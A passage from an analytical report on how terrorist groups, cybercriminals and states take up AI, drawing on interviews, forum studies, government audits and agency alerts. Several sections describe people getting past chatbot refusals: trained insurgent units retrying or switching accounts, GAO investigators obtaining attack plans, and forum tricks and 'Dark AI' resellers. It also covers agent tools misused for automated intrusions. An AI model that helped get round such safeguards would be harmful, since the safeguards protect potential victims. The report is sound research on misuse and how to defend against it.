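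*The Terrorist's Dilemma*, by the political scientist Jacob Shapiro, argues that armed groups must trade efficiency against security, because the messages that coordinate an attack also give intelligence services something to intercept. Broekaert and Clarke think chatbots could ease this trade-off, since a planner who gets advice from a chatbot needs fewer conversations with people. Boko Haram's procedure of restricting access seems designed to get some of that benefit while exposing only a few devices. It also suits a region with poor internet access, because one connected specialist can serve many fighters who are offline. In Chad, where Boko Haram also operates, only 13 per cent of people were online in 2025. But questions have to wait for the specialist, and a commander decides which ones are worth asking.

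HSToday's summary argues that the units make the capability more durable than any single member's knowledge. This is plausible because the technical knowledge in a commercial model survives the death of the person who consults it, whereas much of the skill of Islamic State's bomb engineers was lost when they died in Mosul. A replacement would still need a working account and enough experience to recognise a bad answer. If an air strike killed most of a unit, the group would presumably need its foreign trainers again.

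### How far to trust the interviews

Twenty-seven people are a small sample of a movement with thousands of fighters, and they were recalling events from months or years earlier. Some may have exaggerated to interest a researcher, or played down what they did themselves. But Juelich averaged more than one interview per person, which gave her a chance to notice contradictions. Members of two hostile factions independently described foreign trainers, specialist units and restricted access. Their agreement makes it hard to dismiss the units as one man's exaggeration, but it doesn't show how many commanders consult them or how often.

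The study does not measure how much AI improved the group's attacks, and Juelich doesn't claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. The fighter's story about sending 20 men instead of 200 shows why AI's effect is hard to isolate. A force that has just lost 60 men has a good reason to try smaller units with or without AI, and guerrillas have long preferred them. AI may have given the group the idea, hastened a change it would have made anyway, or given commanders who already wanted the change an argument for it. Claims about more powerful explosives are easier to believe because the fighters could see the result, but there is still no comparison with what the bomb-makers would have learned without AI.

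Juelich also didn't test whether the methods her interviewees used to get past refusals would work on current models. Although some former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, the group's use of AI remained conventional. Aum Shinrikyo's failures suggest that such weapons are hard to obtain even for a group that wants them.

### Islamic State and al-Qaeda

The public efforts of Islamic State's supporters to use AI in 2023 look amateurish compared with the teaching its operatives may have been giving commanders in Nigeria that year. Broekaert and Clarke, who monitor those supporters online, first saw them use generative AI in about 2023, to make propaganda images. In August 2023 the Qimam Electronic Foundation, an unofficial outlet that gives supporters technical advice, published an article on how to use ChatGPT safely. The article did not discuss whether Islam permitted the technology.

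After Islamic State attacked the Crocus City Hall concert venue in Moscow in March 2024, a supporter circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. Other supporters asked whether it was acceptable to use tools that unbelievers had built and trained. Later videos blurred the presenter's face, apparently because of the religious prohibition on making images of living beings. In May, another supporter made similar bulletins to claim attacks in Afghanistan. Official Islamic State media also seem to have used AI for images and translation.

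Islamic State's Khorasan branch, based in Afghanistan and Pakistan, was the first to give its followers guidance on AI. In an article in the June 2025 issue of its magazine, *Voice of Khorasan*, the branch called the use of AI *fard al-'ayn*, a personal duty of every Muslim. It soon withdrew the ruling and said it was a mistake. Some researchers attribute the retraction to ridicule from other jihadists. The branch left the rest of the article up and published another on AI in the next issue.

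Neither article would have taught an experienced user much. They warned readers about privacy, cautiously recommended a chatbot from a company that says it doesn't collect identifying data, and suggested harmless uses such as thinking up ideas for a modest-fashion business. Detection software classified one passage praising AI as entirely machine-written. The magazine contained nothing about using AI to plan attacks.

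The magazine is a poor measure of what Islamic State can do with AI. It is written for scattered sympathisers, and the police would also read any advice on attacks that it printed. A trainer in a camp teaches commanders whom the group has selected, and can watch them work. The group's training can therefore be competent even if its published advice is clumsy, and researchers who rely on published material are likely to underestimate the group.

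Islamic State's online supporters also tend to experiment first and receive official approval later, while in Nigeria the leaders chose who would learn. Broekaert and Clarke found supporters on the group's private chat server asking chatbots, or talking about asking them, for help with explosives, cyberattacks and drones. Ideas were much more common than evidence that anyone had carried them out. Some were also interested in models they could run on their own computers, because then no company could report them. Broekaert and Clarke found little evidence that AI had enlarged the propaganda's audience or brought in recruits, though they note that even a few new or newly motivated supporters could matter.

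There is less evidence of al-Qaeda using AI, and most of it concerns affiliates and sympathisers. Two analysts, Niccola Milnes and Rida Lyammouri, suspect that JNIM, its affiliate in the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara, already uses open AI models to modify its attack drones, because of how the drones have improved. Broekaert and Clarke say more evidence is needed. According to Tech Against Terrorism research described in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026), a cell in India aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. The cell's use of ChatGPT doesn't show that al-Qaeda's leaders have a policy on AI or run courses like those in Nigeria.

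The Middle East Media Research Institute, which monitors jihadist media, took a more alarmed view in a 117-page report, summarised in *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (Swindle, 2025). The institute found that supporters of both organisations were following AI closely and using it to think of new ideas, and it argued that nobody can predict the biggest threats. Even if this is right, it doesn't help much in working out which groups will adopt AI and for what.

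### Lone attackers

A lone attacker doesn't face the same organisational obstacles, because he doesn't need a unit, a training course or a commander's permission. AI may also supply the coaching that lone attackers have lacked. Islamic State used to coach some of its sympathisers through "virtual planners", members who gave instructions over messaging apps. Broekaert and Clarke expect chatbots to take over more of this role. A chatbot is available at any hour and can't be an undercover police officer, though its operator may keep a record of everything the user types. It can explain a method repeatedly and in different words, but it can't correct the attacker's technique in person.

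Several organisations count plots and attacks that involved AI. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) found a notable rise that year in cases where the perpetrators used AI to prepare. They used it to learn about subjects from explosives to avoiding detection, to picture the planned attack and to get step-by-step advice. ICCT had found at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, and in October 2026 it examined twelve in detail, leaving out people who only made propaganda. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (Tech Against Terrorism, 2026) counts more than thirty cases, involving at least eleven different AI tools, and includes mass violence with no terrorist motive.

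Publicly known plots with AI are a small minority of the total. Ten countries in the European Union reported 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, and police in 21 countries arrested 486 people for terrorism-related offences, according to Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026). Most of the attacks and plots involved lone actors or small cells. The comparison is rough, since many of the arrests were probably for things like fundraising or spreading propaganda, which ICCT doesn't count. But ICCT's eleven plots are also spread over a longer period and a larger area, which makes their share even smaller.

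The true share could be higher, because police don't always publish what they find on a suspect's phone and many foiled plots never become public. But chat logs also make good evidence, so plotters who confide in a chatbot may be more likely to get caught and counted than those who don't. The count can also rise simply because more people use chatbots, just as nearly every attacker now owns a smartphone. Counts therefore can't show whether AI makes attacks more frequent or more deadly.

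Jaswant Singh Chail discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. British police arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, and a court later convicted him of treason. His case is mainly one of encouragement, since he needed little technical help to attack with a crossbow. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for Parliament, drew attention to the case in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall 2025). The report also considers seven kinds of harm that terrorists might do with generative AI, and whether existing law covers them.

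In April 2025, police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser on suspicion of planning to attack the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque. Investigators found ChatGPT logs full of violent fantasies and questions about making and storing explosives, but no imminent plot. In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack, and they allege that AI may have played a part in the planning. The allegation does not yet establish what the teenager asked or whether the answers were useful.

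In the Vienna case, AI may have brought a fantasist closer to violence, or it may mainly have given the police a written record of his thinking. Companies have begun to intervene earlier in such conversations. In April 2026 the start-up Throughline announced a service that offers support from people and chatbots to OpenAI users who show signs of radicalisation. The service might help a lonely teenager, but it is unlikely to have much effect on a trained member of Boko Haram.

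### How far refusals deter

Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with attacks, but the models do not always refuse. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, got feasible attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the investigators triggered safeguards on every platform but overcame them, and that each plan took less than 12 hours. In Tech Against Terrorism's July benchmark, models fully refused 57 per cent of requests. In a later round with more than 130 models, three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, though one complete answer on a mass-casualty subject was enough for a model to fail.

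These results fit the accounts of Boko Haram's former members, who met refusals but described them as manageable. When a model refused, trained users could try again, ask their foreign trainers or switch accounts. A refusal delays such a group and may lose it an account, but its units exist partly to handle these setbacks. GAO's investigators were also patient professionals with a task to complete, so their success is better evidence about organised groups than about an impulsive nineteen-year-old.

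A refusal may deter people who are only half serious or who take it as a sign that the company is watching. Model tests can't detect this effect, because the people deterred give up and leave nothing to count. For lone attackers, what the company does after a refusal may matter more than the refusal itself. GAO found that platforms sometimes suspended accounts, but the Tumbler Ridge shooting showed that closing an account doesn't stop an attacker if nobody alerts the police.

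The information in the plans was not new, but the models assembled it in hours rather than the weeks or months GAO would have expected. This is a form of uplift because it saves time for somebody who would otherwise have done the research. GAO used surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were viable. It didn't have a second team prepare plans without AI, so the weeks or months are an estimate. Many attackers choose knives or cars, which require little research, so AI would save them little time.

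### Whether AI changes terrorism

Sceptics think AI offers armed groups a series of efficiency gains. A planner could already study a target from his laptop with maps and public photographs, and AI helps him do this faster. Terrorists rarely need cutting-edge scientific knowledge, and a plausible but wrong answer from a model could get them killed. AI makes propaganda easier to produce, but everyone else can produce more too, and an audience with too much to watch won't necessarily watch more propaganda. People also usually become terrorists through relationships and grievances, which any number of AI-generated videos can't easily replace. CSIS expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

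Using AI can also hurt a group's standing with its supporters. Stephane Baele and Lewys Brace, who study extremists and AI, note that supporters may see machine-made material as inauthentic and think less of whoever produced it. This seems especially likely for jihadists, whose authority rests on scripture and scholars, and would explain the unease over the AI newsreader and the mockery of the Khorasan branch. The risk doesn't apply to a commander who privately asks a chatbot how to repair a captured weapon, because his followers need not know he used one.

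*In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports by security services in 23 EU countries and found that the overall threat was persistent and had not fundamentally changed. The reports date mostly from 2025 and concern terrorism in general, so they are weak evidence about AI in particular. They would presumably show a sudden rise in deadly attacks in Europe, whatever its cause, but they can't show what happens in a camp in Nigeria.

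Juelich, by contrast, told AFP that terrorist groups had adopted AI much faster and more systematically than researchers had thought. They disagree partly because they looked in different places. In June 2025 the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET 2025) judged that African terrorist groups used AI with "little sophistication", and it mentioned ISWAP's editing of videos and text. By then, if Juelich's interviewees are right, foreign trainers had been visiting ISWAP for about two years. In an unpublished 2026 paper, the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer observed that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI, which he attributed to a lack of operational need. A group that limits its AI work to a few trusted people will look from outside as if it isn't using AI, so the online evidence was bound to miss most of what Juelich found.

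Field research has the opposite bias. Researchers work where they have contacts, and positive findings attract more attention. Nobody has published comparable interviews with former members of a dozen other groups, some of which may have tried chatbots and lost interest. Boko Haram also had outside help that an isolated insurgency might not get. The finding that adoption was underestimated is well supported for these two factions. How far it applies elsewhere depends on how many other groups Islamic State's trainers visited, which nobody outside the network seems to know.

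In the rest of the disagreement, one side is talking about adoption and the other about uplift, and both can be right. A group can use AI in its daily work and still carry out the same raids and bombings, only somewhat better, which is roughly what Juelich's interviewees describe. The sceptics would call this efficiency, which seems fair for a lone attacker with a knife, since AI adds little to what he could do anyway. For an insurgency that attacks constantly, efficiency may be the larger danger. If better advice kept one bomb in twenty from failing, the attacks would look just like earlier ones, but many more people would die over a year.

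Researchers may be able to get better evidence of uplift by comparing the later attacks of ISWAP commanders who attended the training sessions with those of commanders who did not, if they can find out who attended. They would have to account for the likelihood that the faction sent its most capable people. If the trained commanders lost fewer men or hit more of their targets than expected from their earlier records, that would be much stronger evidence of uplift than a fighter's recollection that the AI had helped.

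## How criminal groups take up AI

Visiting instructors set up AI accounts for Boko Haram's commanders and taught them what to do when a model refused a request. A criminal gang can buy much the same help from strangers online. Deciding whether to use AI is also easier for a gang, because it can measure the benefit in money.

### How profit changes the decision

Criminals who run high-volume schemes do the same thing thousands of times, so even a tiny improvement can make a new tool worth setting up. Unlike an insurgent commander trying a new way of raiding, a fraud ring can also find out quickly whether the tool works. It can send its old message to half the list and an AI-written one to the other half, then compare the takings a few days later.

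Criminal groups can also buy the tools and skills they lack. According to *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), the hackers of the 1980s were a small, skilled group who built their own tools. Later hackers began to sell tools, but buyers struggled to use them, so sellers also offered help with the set-up. Eventually it became more profitable to sell the finished service. Today some groups specialise in breaking into systems and selling the access, others rent out networks of hijacked computers, and their customers may have almost no technical skill.

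In Horowitz's terms, suppliers in the market hold much of the organisational capital. A gang can hire someone who already knows how to use AI instead of retraining its members, and it can drop the supplier if the results are poor. AI services have followed the same pattern. Hughes and colleagues summarise 2023 research on 212 criminal services that sold access to AI models without their restrictions. All of them ran on eight underlying models or services.

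The criminal market is bad at inventing things because criminals have no research budgets or outside investors, they cheat each other, and well-paid legal jobs attract the best programmers. Hughes and colleagues therefore expect criminals to adapt mature products that others have developed. Governments and companies have supplied some of these products for years. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) notes that commercial spyware and remote-access software had already made sophisticated attacks easier.

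Criminal groups have mainly been short of skilled labour, according to Murphy and Stone (2025) in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. There are far more vulnerable companies than people trained to break into them, so attackers choose the targets that pay best. Suppose a break-in at a small manufacturer takes $2,000 of a skilled hacker's time and brings in $500 on average. The attack would lose money, so no one attempts it. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the attack becomes profitable, even though the firm's defences and finances haven't changed.

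Many firms have relied on being unattractive targets. In a British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 per cent used two-factor authentication. Murphy and Stone add that fear of prison deters more attacks than one would expect from profit calculations alone, and making attacks cheaper doesn't remove that fear.

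### The study of cybercrime forums

Hughes and colleagues studied what criminals do with AI, rather than what security companies say they do. They searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (telling a model in plain language what program to write, with little attention to the code). They found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. A later sample extended the period to 10 July 2026 and brought the total to 175,290 threads.

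Software sorted the threads by topic, and two researchers read about 3,200 of those in the original sample. Six hundred were drawn at random, and an AI model picked the rest because they seemed to concern vibe coding. About a fifth of the model's picks were irrelevant, and it nearly always got the finer categories wrong. It also favoured long, detailed posts about coding, so its picks alone would have given a misleading picture. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions. For 2026, the researchers read another 575 threads.

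The researchers set out two extreme outcomes in advance. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", a name from a Japanese science-fiction series, AI agents replace most of a gang's specialists, and one person can run a "crime gang in a box". In "vibercrime", AI makes coding and paperwork easier, but the business of cybercrime stays much as it was. They also identified several paths adoption might take.

| Path | What it would involve | What forum members were doing |
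|---|---|---|
| Coding and break-ins | Using AI to write attack tools or speed up intrusions | Ordinary programming, mostly by people who could already code |
| New targets | Attacking companies' chatbots or badly written AI code | Discussing news stories, with a little interest in flawed AI-built websites |
| Logistics | Handing servers, payments and customers to AI | Generating content and running fake accounts, with little use of agents |
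| Deception | Automating conversations and faking voices or faces | Romance scams and fake profiles; company fraud was mostly speculation |
| Evading safeguards | Tricking or retraining mainstream models | Looking for tricks that soon stopped working, and reselling accounts |

The gap between advertising and use was widest for "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers claimed to have stripped of safeguards or trained for crime. Until late 2024, developers advertised new ones on most of the major forums. Many members asked for free access and speculated about the future of hacking, but the researchers found no significant evidence that anyone had succeeded with these products. People who said they had built one of the most publicised models shut it down and admitted that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT with a well-known trick.

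Members who made money from AI mostly used it to produce more cheap content. They filled websites with AI-written articles to earn advertising revenue, or sold AI-written e-books for perhaps a few hundred dollars a week. Even this took a lot of copying, editing and disguising. Google's AI summaries were also drawing readers away from such sites, so members used AI partly to make up for falling income per page.

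After January 2026, forum members began using Claude for coding in large numbers, much as legitimate software companies did. They still used it mainly for generic work. Beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, while others announced finished AI-assisted projects and then complained that they couldn't make money from them. Fraudsters profited from the demand by selling access to Claude that they didn't have.

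The researchers also concluded that AI companies' safeguards worked better than critics assume. From late 2024, members reported that ways of getting past refusals often stopped working within a week. Some switched to open models on their own machines, but found them slower and less useful. A determined criminal could get around the safeguards, but the repeated interruptions made it hard to build a business on a closed model.

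#### What silence on a forum shows

Anyone can join these forums, so the study provides little evidence about invitation-only groups or large ransomware gangs. Someone with a profitable new method also has good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that sellers would want to show off real gains. They also argue that if AI were transforming break-ins, a market in tools and tutorials should have appeared, and they found no such market.

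That is a fair argument about tools that many people could use, but silence on the forums can mean more than one thing. Discussion of machine-written articles peaked early and then declined, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the method had matured and no longer needed explaining. They can distinguish this from the lack of talk about AI malware because members never shared an early burst of successes with malware. But if a few skilled groups had worked out a method in private, the forums would have looked the same.

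The topic counts are also rough, because the software assigned no topic to 43.7 per cent of threads on six forum boards devoted to AI. The close reading is therefore better evidence than the graphs. It supports the limited conclusion that, up to July 2026, AI had not transformed hacking on the open forums.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

That same month, a developer released ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI agents to test computer systems for weaknesses. Attackers were abusing it within weeks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). In a November alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI said the misuse had begun by August. It described profit-driven attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. In some intrusions, the attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in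 under three hours.

In January 2024 the NCSC, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, forecast that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks. On 24 November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) summarises the NCSC's explanation that attackers were combining freely available agent programs with cheap, capable open models, or with commercial models, using access bought from illegal resellers. The programs were fast, thorough and cost little to run, but they were noisy, and ordinary good security practice would have stopped nearly everything the NCSC saw.

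The origin of these programs fits the forum study well, since criminals took over software that other people had built for legitimate security testing. ARTEX's developer withdrew the program in October, but copies and adapted versions kept circulating, and there was a paid edition. One count of ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November found 8,427, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. ThreatRoundup cautions that some belong to researchers and professional testers. Even so, the figures suggest that the kind of secondary market Hughes and colleagues had looked for but not found was beginning to form a few months later.

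The FBI widened its warning on 5 December. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks, and dates the campaigns to October or earlier. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI.) Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the bureau announced no arrests and didn't identify the groups responsible. It is therefore unclear how many of the attackers were criminals after money and how many worked for states.

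#### Whether AI caused the rise

The NCSC and the FBI have good evidence that attackers used AI, because investigators can recognise an AI agent's speed and behaviour patterns in the records of an attack. Neither agency has published a count of attacks with and without AI. Noisy agents are also easier to notice than careful people, so investigators may overestimate AI's share of all intrusions. Some of the attackers would have broken in without AI, but more slowly.

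Japan has published numbers. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives figures from the country's privacy regulator for reports of unauthorised access to personal information:

| Period | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

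The October jump is hard to dismiss, and it came at about the same time as the agent programs spread. But reports had already roughly doubled between April and August, mostly before anyone could have used ARTEX. The regulator's count also doesn't record whether an attacker used AI. *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the attacks to AI tools. That may well be right, but the rise in reports can't establish it.

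*Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan*, a news report from December 2026, suggests another reason for the increase. If an attacker breaks into one supplier and fifty of its customers each file a report, one attack counts as fifty incidents. The ransomware group Qilin has called Japan's computer security among the weakest in the world, according to News On Japan's *Japan's Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Exposed as AI-Powered Attacks Rise*. Long-standing weakness could explain why attackers chose Japan but not why reports multiplied in October. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* offers the explanation that AI has removed the difficulty foreign criminals used to have with Japanese. That would explain a rise over several years better than a fivefold jump in a few weeks.

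Attacks can also surge without the new programs. *UK faces surge in major cyber attacks, NCSC warns* (Kaye) reports that the NCSC handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to September 2025, up from 89 the year before. People could easily blame AI for too much. The FBI's first ARTEX alert, in November 2026, coincided with a run of failures at Microsoft, American banks and air traffic control, but *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking the failures to the program.

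AI developers can see what criminals type into their models, which governments can't. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarising a year of Anthropic's threat reports, writes that Anthropic found low-skilled attackers working at the technical level of far more capable ones. Such reports, including Google's, can show which steps the AI carried out, which is better evidence of its contribution than a national total. However, each company sees only its own service, and Mishcon de Reya notes that the most capable attackers may use open models to avoid being watched. Companies also have to guess a user's skill from the conversation, and an expert who lets the model do everything can look much like a beginner.

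AI most likely contributed substantially to the autumn rise in attacks, since investigators in two countries saw it being used and it could plausibly explain the speed of the rise. Nobody has shown what share of the extra attacks it caused.

### Fraud, extortion and intrusion

In fraud, AI mostly replaces labour. Romance scammers have long used packs of photographs and ready-made conversations, and AI lets them hold more conversations or make a few of them more convincing. AI replaces skill when the fraudster can't write the victim's language or imitate a particular voice. One forum member described answering customers with a cloned voice and, if they remained suspicious, appearing on a live video call with a false face.

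But more fraud doesn't bring in proportionately more money. Forum members complained that people had become warier and that some lonely men now talked to chatbots instead. When members discussed copying a popular AI-generated influencer, one guessed that 4,995 out of 5,000 imitators would fail, because the company behind the original had succeeded through advertising and thousands of fake followers. Some scammers instead charged more for conversation with a real woman.

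There is less evidence about the use of AI in extortion. Ransomware gangs could already rent the software that locks a victim's files, and Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of using AI to improve or expand that business. But ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, reports that more attackers now skip the encryption and threaten to publish stolen data. A gang that does this has to work out which of perhaps a million files would embarrass the victim, and then negotiate, often in a foreign language. A language model should be good at both. That would mainly save labour, and the gang would still need a way to break into the victim's systems and a way to collect the ransom.

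Intrusion has changed the most since the summer. Before then, beginners used scripts written by others, and experts used chatbots in place of search engines and reference sheets. Neither group gained much. An agent program now does the tedious work of trying one known weakness after another, and selects what to try next when an attempt fails. People still choose the targets and supervise the work, according to ThreatRoundup, but one person can supervise many attempts at once.

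The NCSC says these programs give the typical attacker no new capability, yet it also describes "an uplift in capability". Both can be true if the programs use old techniques but apply them faster and more persistently. A firm that left a security weakness unfixed for years might have escaped notice when attackers had to search for targets by hand, but it probably won't now.

### Whether novices can do experts' work

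The NCSC argued in 2024 that AI would lower the barrier to entry for novice criminals, and the FBI now says that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets. Most of the evidence from the forums suggests otherwise. Members repeatedly said that a user had to know enough programming to ask for the right thing and spot mistakes. When one member posted instructions for disguising malware with a chatbot's help, another replied that the result would be very easy to defend against.

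The disagreement arises partly because the evidence comes from different periods. Forum members were mostly describing chatbots and coding assistants, which return an answer and leave the user to judge it, which a novice can't do. Agent programs run the attempt, detect failures and try again, so they supply some of the judgement that novices lacked. The forum study ended before these programs spread, so its finding about beginners may already be out of date for simple intrusions.

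The evidence is less likely to be out of date for the non-technical side of cybercrime. Hughes and colleagues argue that a lack of technical skill was never the main obstacle for most cybercriminals, since they could buy ready-made tools. Their difficulties were in finding customers, managing accounts, avoiding bans and turning stolen goods into money. Novices also come to cybercrime forums as much for company and reputation as for instruction, and a chatbot offers little company or reputation.

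Experts gain from agents too, perhaps more than beginners do. Someone who knows which stolen data will sell can direct twenty agents towards it, while a beginner may break into as many companies without knowing what to take. It is hard to say who has gained more in practice, because the authorities haven't identified most of the people behind the autumn attacks. The thousands of visible control panels may point to careless or inexperienced users, since a professional criminal would presumably hide one. But an unknown number of the panels belong to legitimate testers.

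A break-in harms its victims about as much whether or not the intruder can make money from it. If a beginner copies a hospital's records and can't find a buyer, a stranger still has the patients' records. If AI makes break-ins easier but not more profitable, many novices will eventually give up, but much of the damage will come from their attempts before they quit.

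## How states build, buy and copy AI for attack and repression

Unlike criminal gangs, which judge AI by what it earns, governments can keep paying for a system that never makes money. The richest states can afford to train their own models and have enough work for them, from translating intercepted calls to sorting police reports. But states have more to fear than gangs do from a supplier cutting them off, because an army that has built its planning around a foreign service could lose it in the middle of a war, whereas a gang can open another account.

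A supplier may also leak its customers' secrets. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of secretly forwarding customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as its own model's. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), some forwarded requests contained sensitive data, including working login credentials tied to a Russian defence agency. Those credentials reached an American company, although the person who entered them presumably thought they were using a Chinese service.

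Large bureaucracies resist change, as Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory would predict, but some of their caution is reasonable. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a company that gets more out of capable AI by giving it access to more files and systems, which makes any break-in more damaging. An intelligence agency faces a similar problem. The net gain is:

gain = (θ + μ) × α − α² ÷ 2 − (α ÷ (α + d)) × λ × α × θ − d

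- α is how widely the organisation uses AI.
- d is what it spends on security.
- θ is how capable the AI is.
- μ is how well prepared the organisation is to use it.
- λ is how much damage a break-in would do.

The fraction α ÷ (α + d) is the probability of a break-in, which falls as security spending rises. If the organisation spends the best amount on security, and λ × θ is greater than 1, the best level of use works out as:

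α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

When μ is 5 and λ is 4, the best level of use is 3 for AI with a capability of 1. That level falls to 2 when capability rises to 4, and returns to 3 only when capability reaches 9. So an agency with a lot to lose may sensibly use less AI for a time as AI gets better. It can avoid this by limiting what each AI system can reach, but that requires reorganisation that bureaucracies are slow to carry out.

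### Why advanced weapons are hard to copy

A state that doesn't want to depend on a supplier can try to copy what others have built. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli think this has become much harder for advanced weapons. Their article *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* (2016) reports that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or bring into service drones that crash into their targets, surveillance drones and autonomous combat aircraft. Making them takes laboratories, test sites and experience that a country can't easily borrow from other industries, and using them takes a supporting organisation and infrastructure.

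Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that copying a weapon is quicker and cheaper than inventing one when two conditions hold. The copier must be able to get the factories, laboratories and skilled people needed to turn a foreign design into a working weapon, and the inventor's know-how must spread easily. Both conditions held around 1900. Japan's navy sailed mostly British-made warships in 1905, and by 1913 it had commissioned two warships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. By the 1980s and 1990s, Japan was a leader in high technology and had worked with American arms makers for decades, but its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16C it was based on and cost at least twice as much.

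The main reason is complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and any of them can interfere with others. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to cut them. Much of the know-how is also tacit. Gilli and Gilli cite the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his coauthors, who wrote that knowledge is hard to steal if it can't be written down.

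They tested the argument on one case where copying should have been hard and another where it should have been easy. Imperial Germany soon caught up with the British dreadnought despite serious obstacles. China had a booming economy, access to world markets and more cyber-espionage than any other country, but by 2018 it still hadn't matched the American F-22 stealth fighter. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) adds that China lagged in jet engines and aerospace software. China has since built its J-20 stealth fighter in large numbers and flown prototypes of newer aircraft, so the American lead was probably less secure than the article suggested, although the number of aircraft doesn't show how well they perform.

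### Why AI could spread faster

Gilli and Gilli dispute the view that software spreads more easily than hardware, arguing that software is among the hardest parts of a modern weapon. The F-35 fighter has 5.6 million lines of code, and a minor fault in them could ground the aircraft. For the opposing view, they quote Emily Goldman and Richard Andres, who argued that states can quickly imitate computer and software capabilities because these need little capital or industrial capacity. They also quote Horowitz, who warned that closer links with commercial industry could make military technology "lootable".

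The two sides have different kinds of software in mind. A fighter's code is useless without the aircraft and has to work with its other systems. A language model is a finished product that works for anyone with a copy and suitable chips, so a state that downloads or steals one can use it without knowing how to build it. The argument about complexity still applies to training the next model and to fitting one into a missile or a command system.

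Gilli and Gilli also ask whether a rival can match the world's best weapon, but many users don't need to. Islamic State's small drones served its purposes, although they were crude by military standards.

### Broad skills and slow change

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, expects AI to change armies slowly. Ding and Dafoe (2021) compare AI with electricity in *Engines of Power*. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, meaning that it keeps improving, has many uses and brings most of its benefits only after other things change to suit it. Factories saved little energy by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The main gains in productivity came when owners rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor. Ding and Dafoe think military effects follow the same pattern, and that armies also benefit indirectly because a more productive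 economy can make more weapons.

Ding and Dafoe expect an army to gain most from a broad technology such as electricity when it can draw on a strong civilian industry. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak for its forces to take full advantage of electricity. Russian electricity production per person did not reach the British level of 1910 until 1930. To separate the effect of weak industry from Russia's other difficulties, Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with submarines, a much narrower technology.

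In his 2024 book, Ding applies the idea to whole economies and argues that spreading a technology widely matters more than inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the leading chemists, but American firms used basic chemical processes in more industries. Ding attributes such differences largely to education and training that give many people ordinary engineering skills, and so considers the United States better placed than China to benefit from AI.

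In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Daniel Drezner argues that Ding's theory explains the past but can't identify the next general-purpose technology in advance. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask how to tell in advance which institutions will spread skills well. Ding answers that these institutions have served the same function in different forms, from night lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees. Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers so fast. If a model can do much of an engineer's work, a shortage of engineers is a weaker barrier to adopting AI than it was to adopting electricity.

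Ding's theory also concerns national power over decades. A secret police force needs only one application to work, and could use it to profile dissidents within months, even if the rest of the government still keeps paper records.

### Why few states have effective cyber forces

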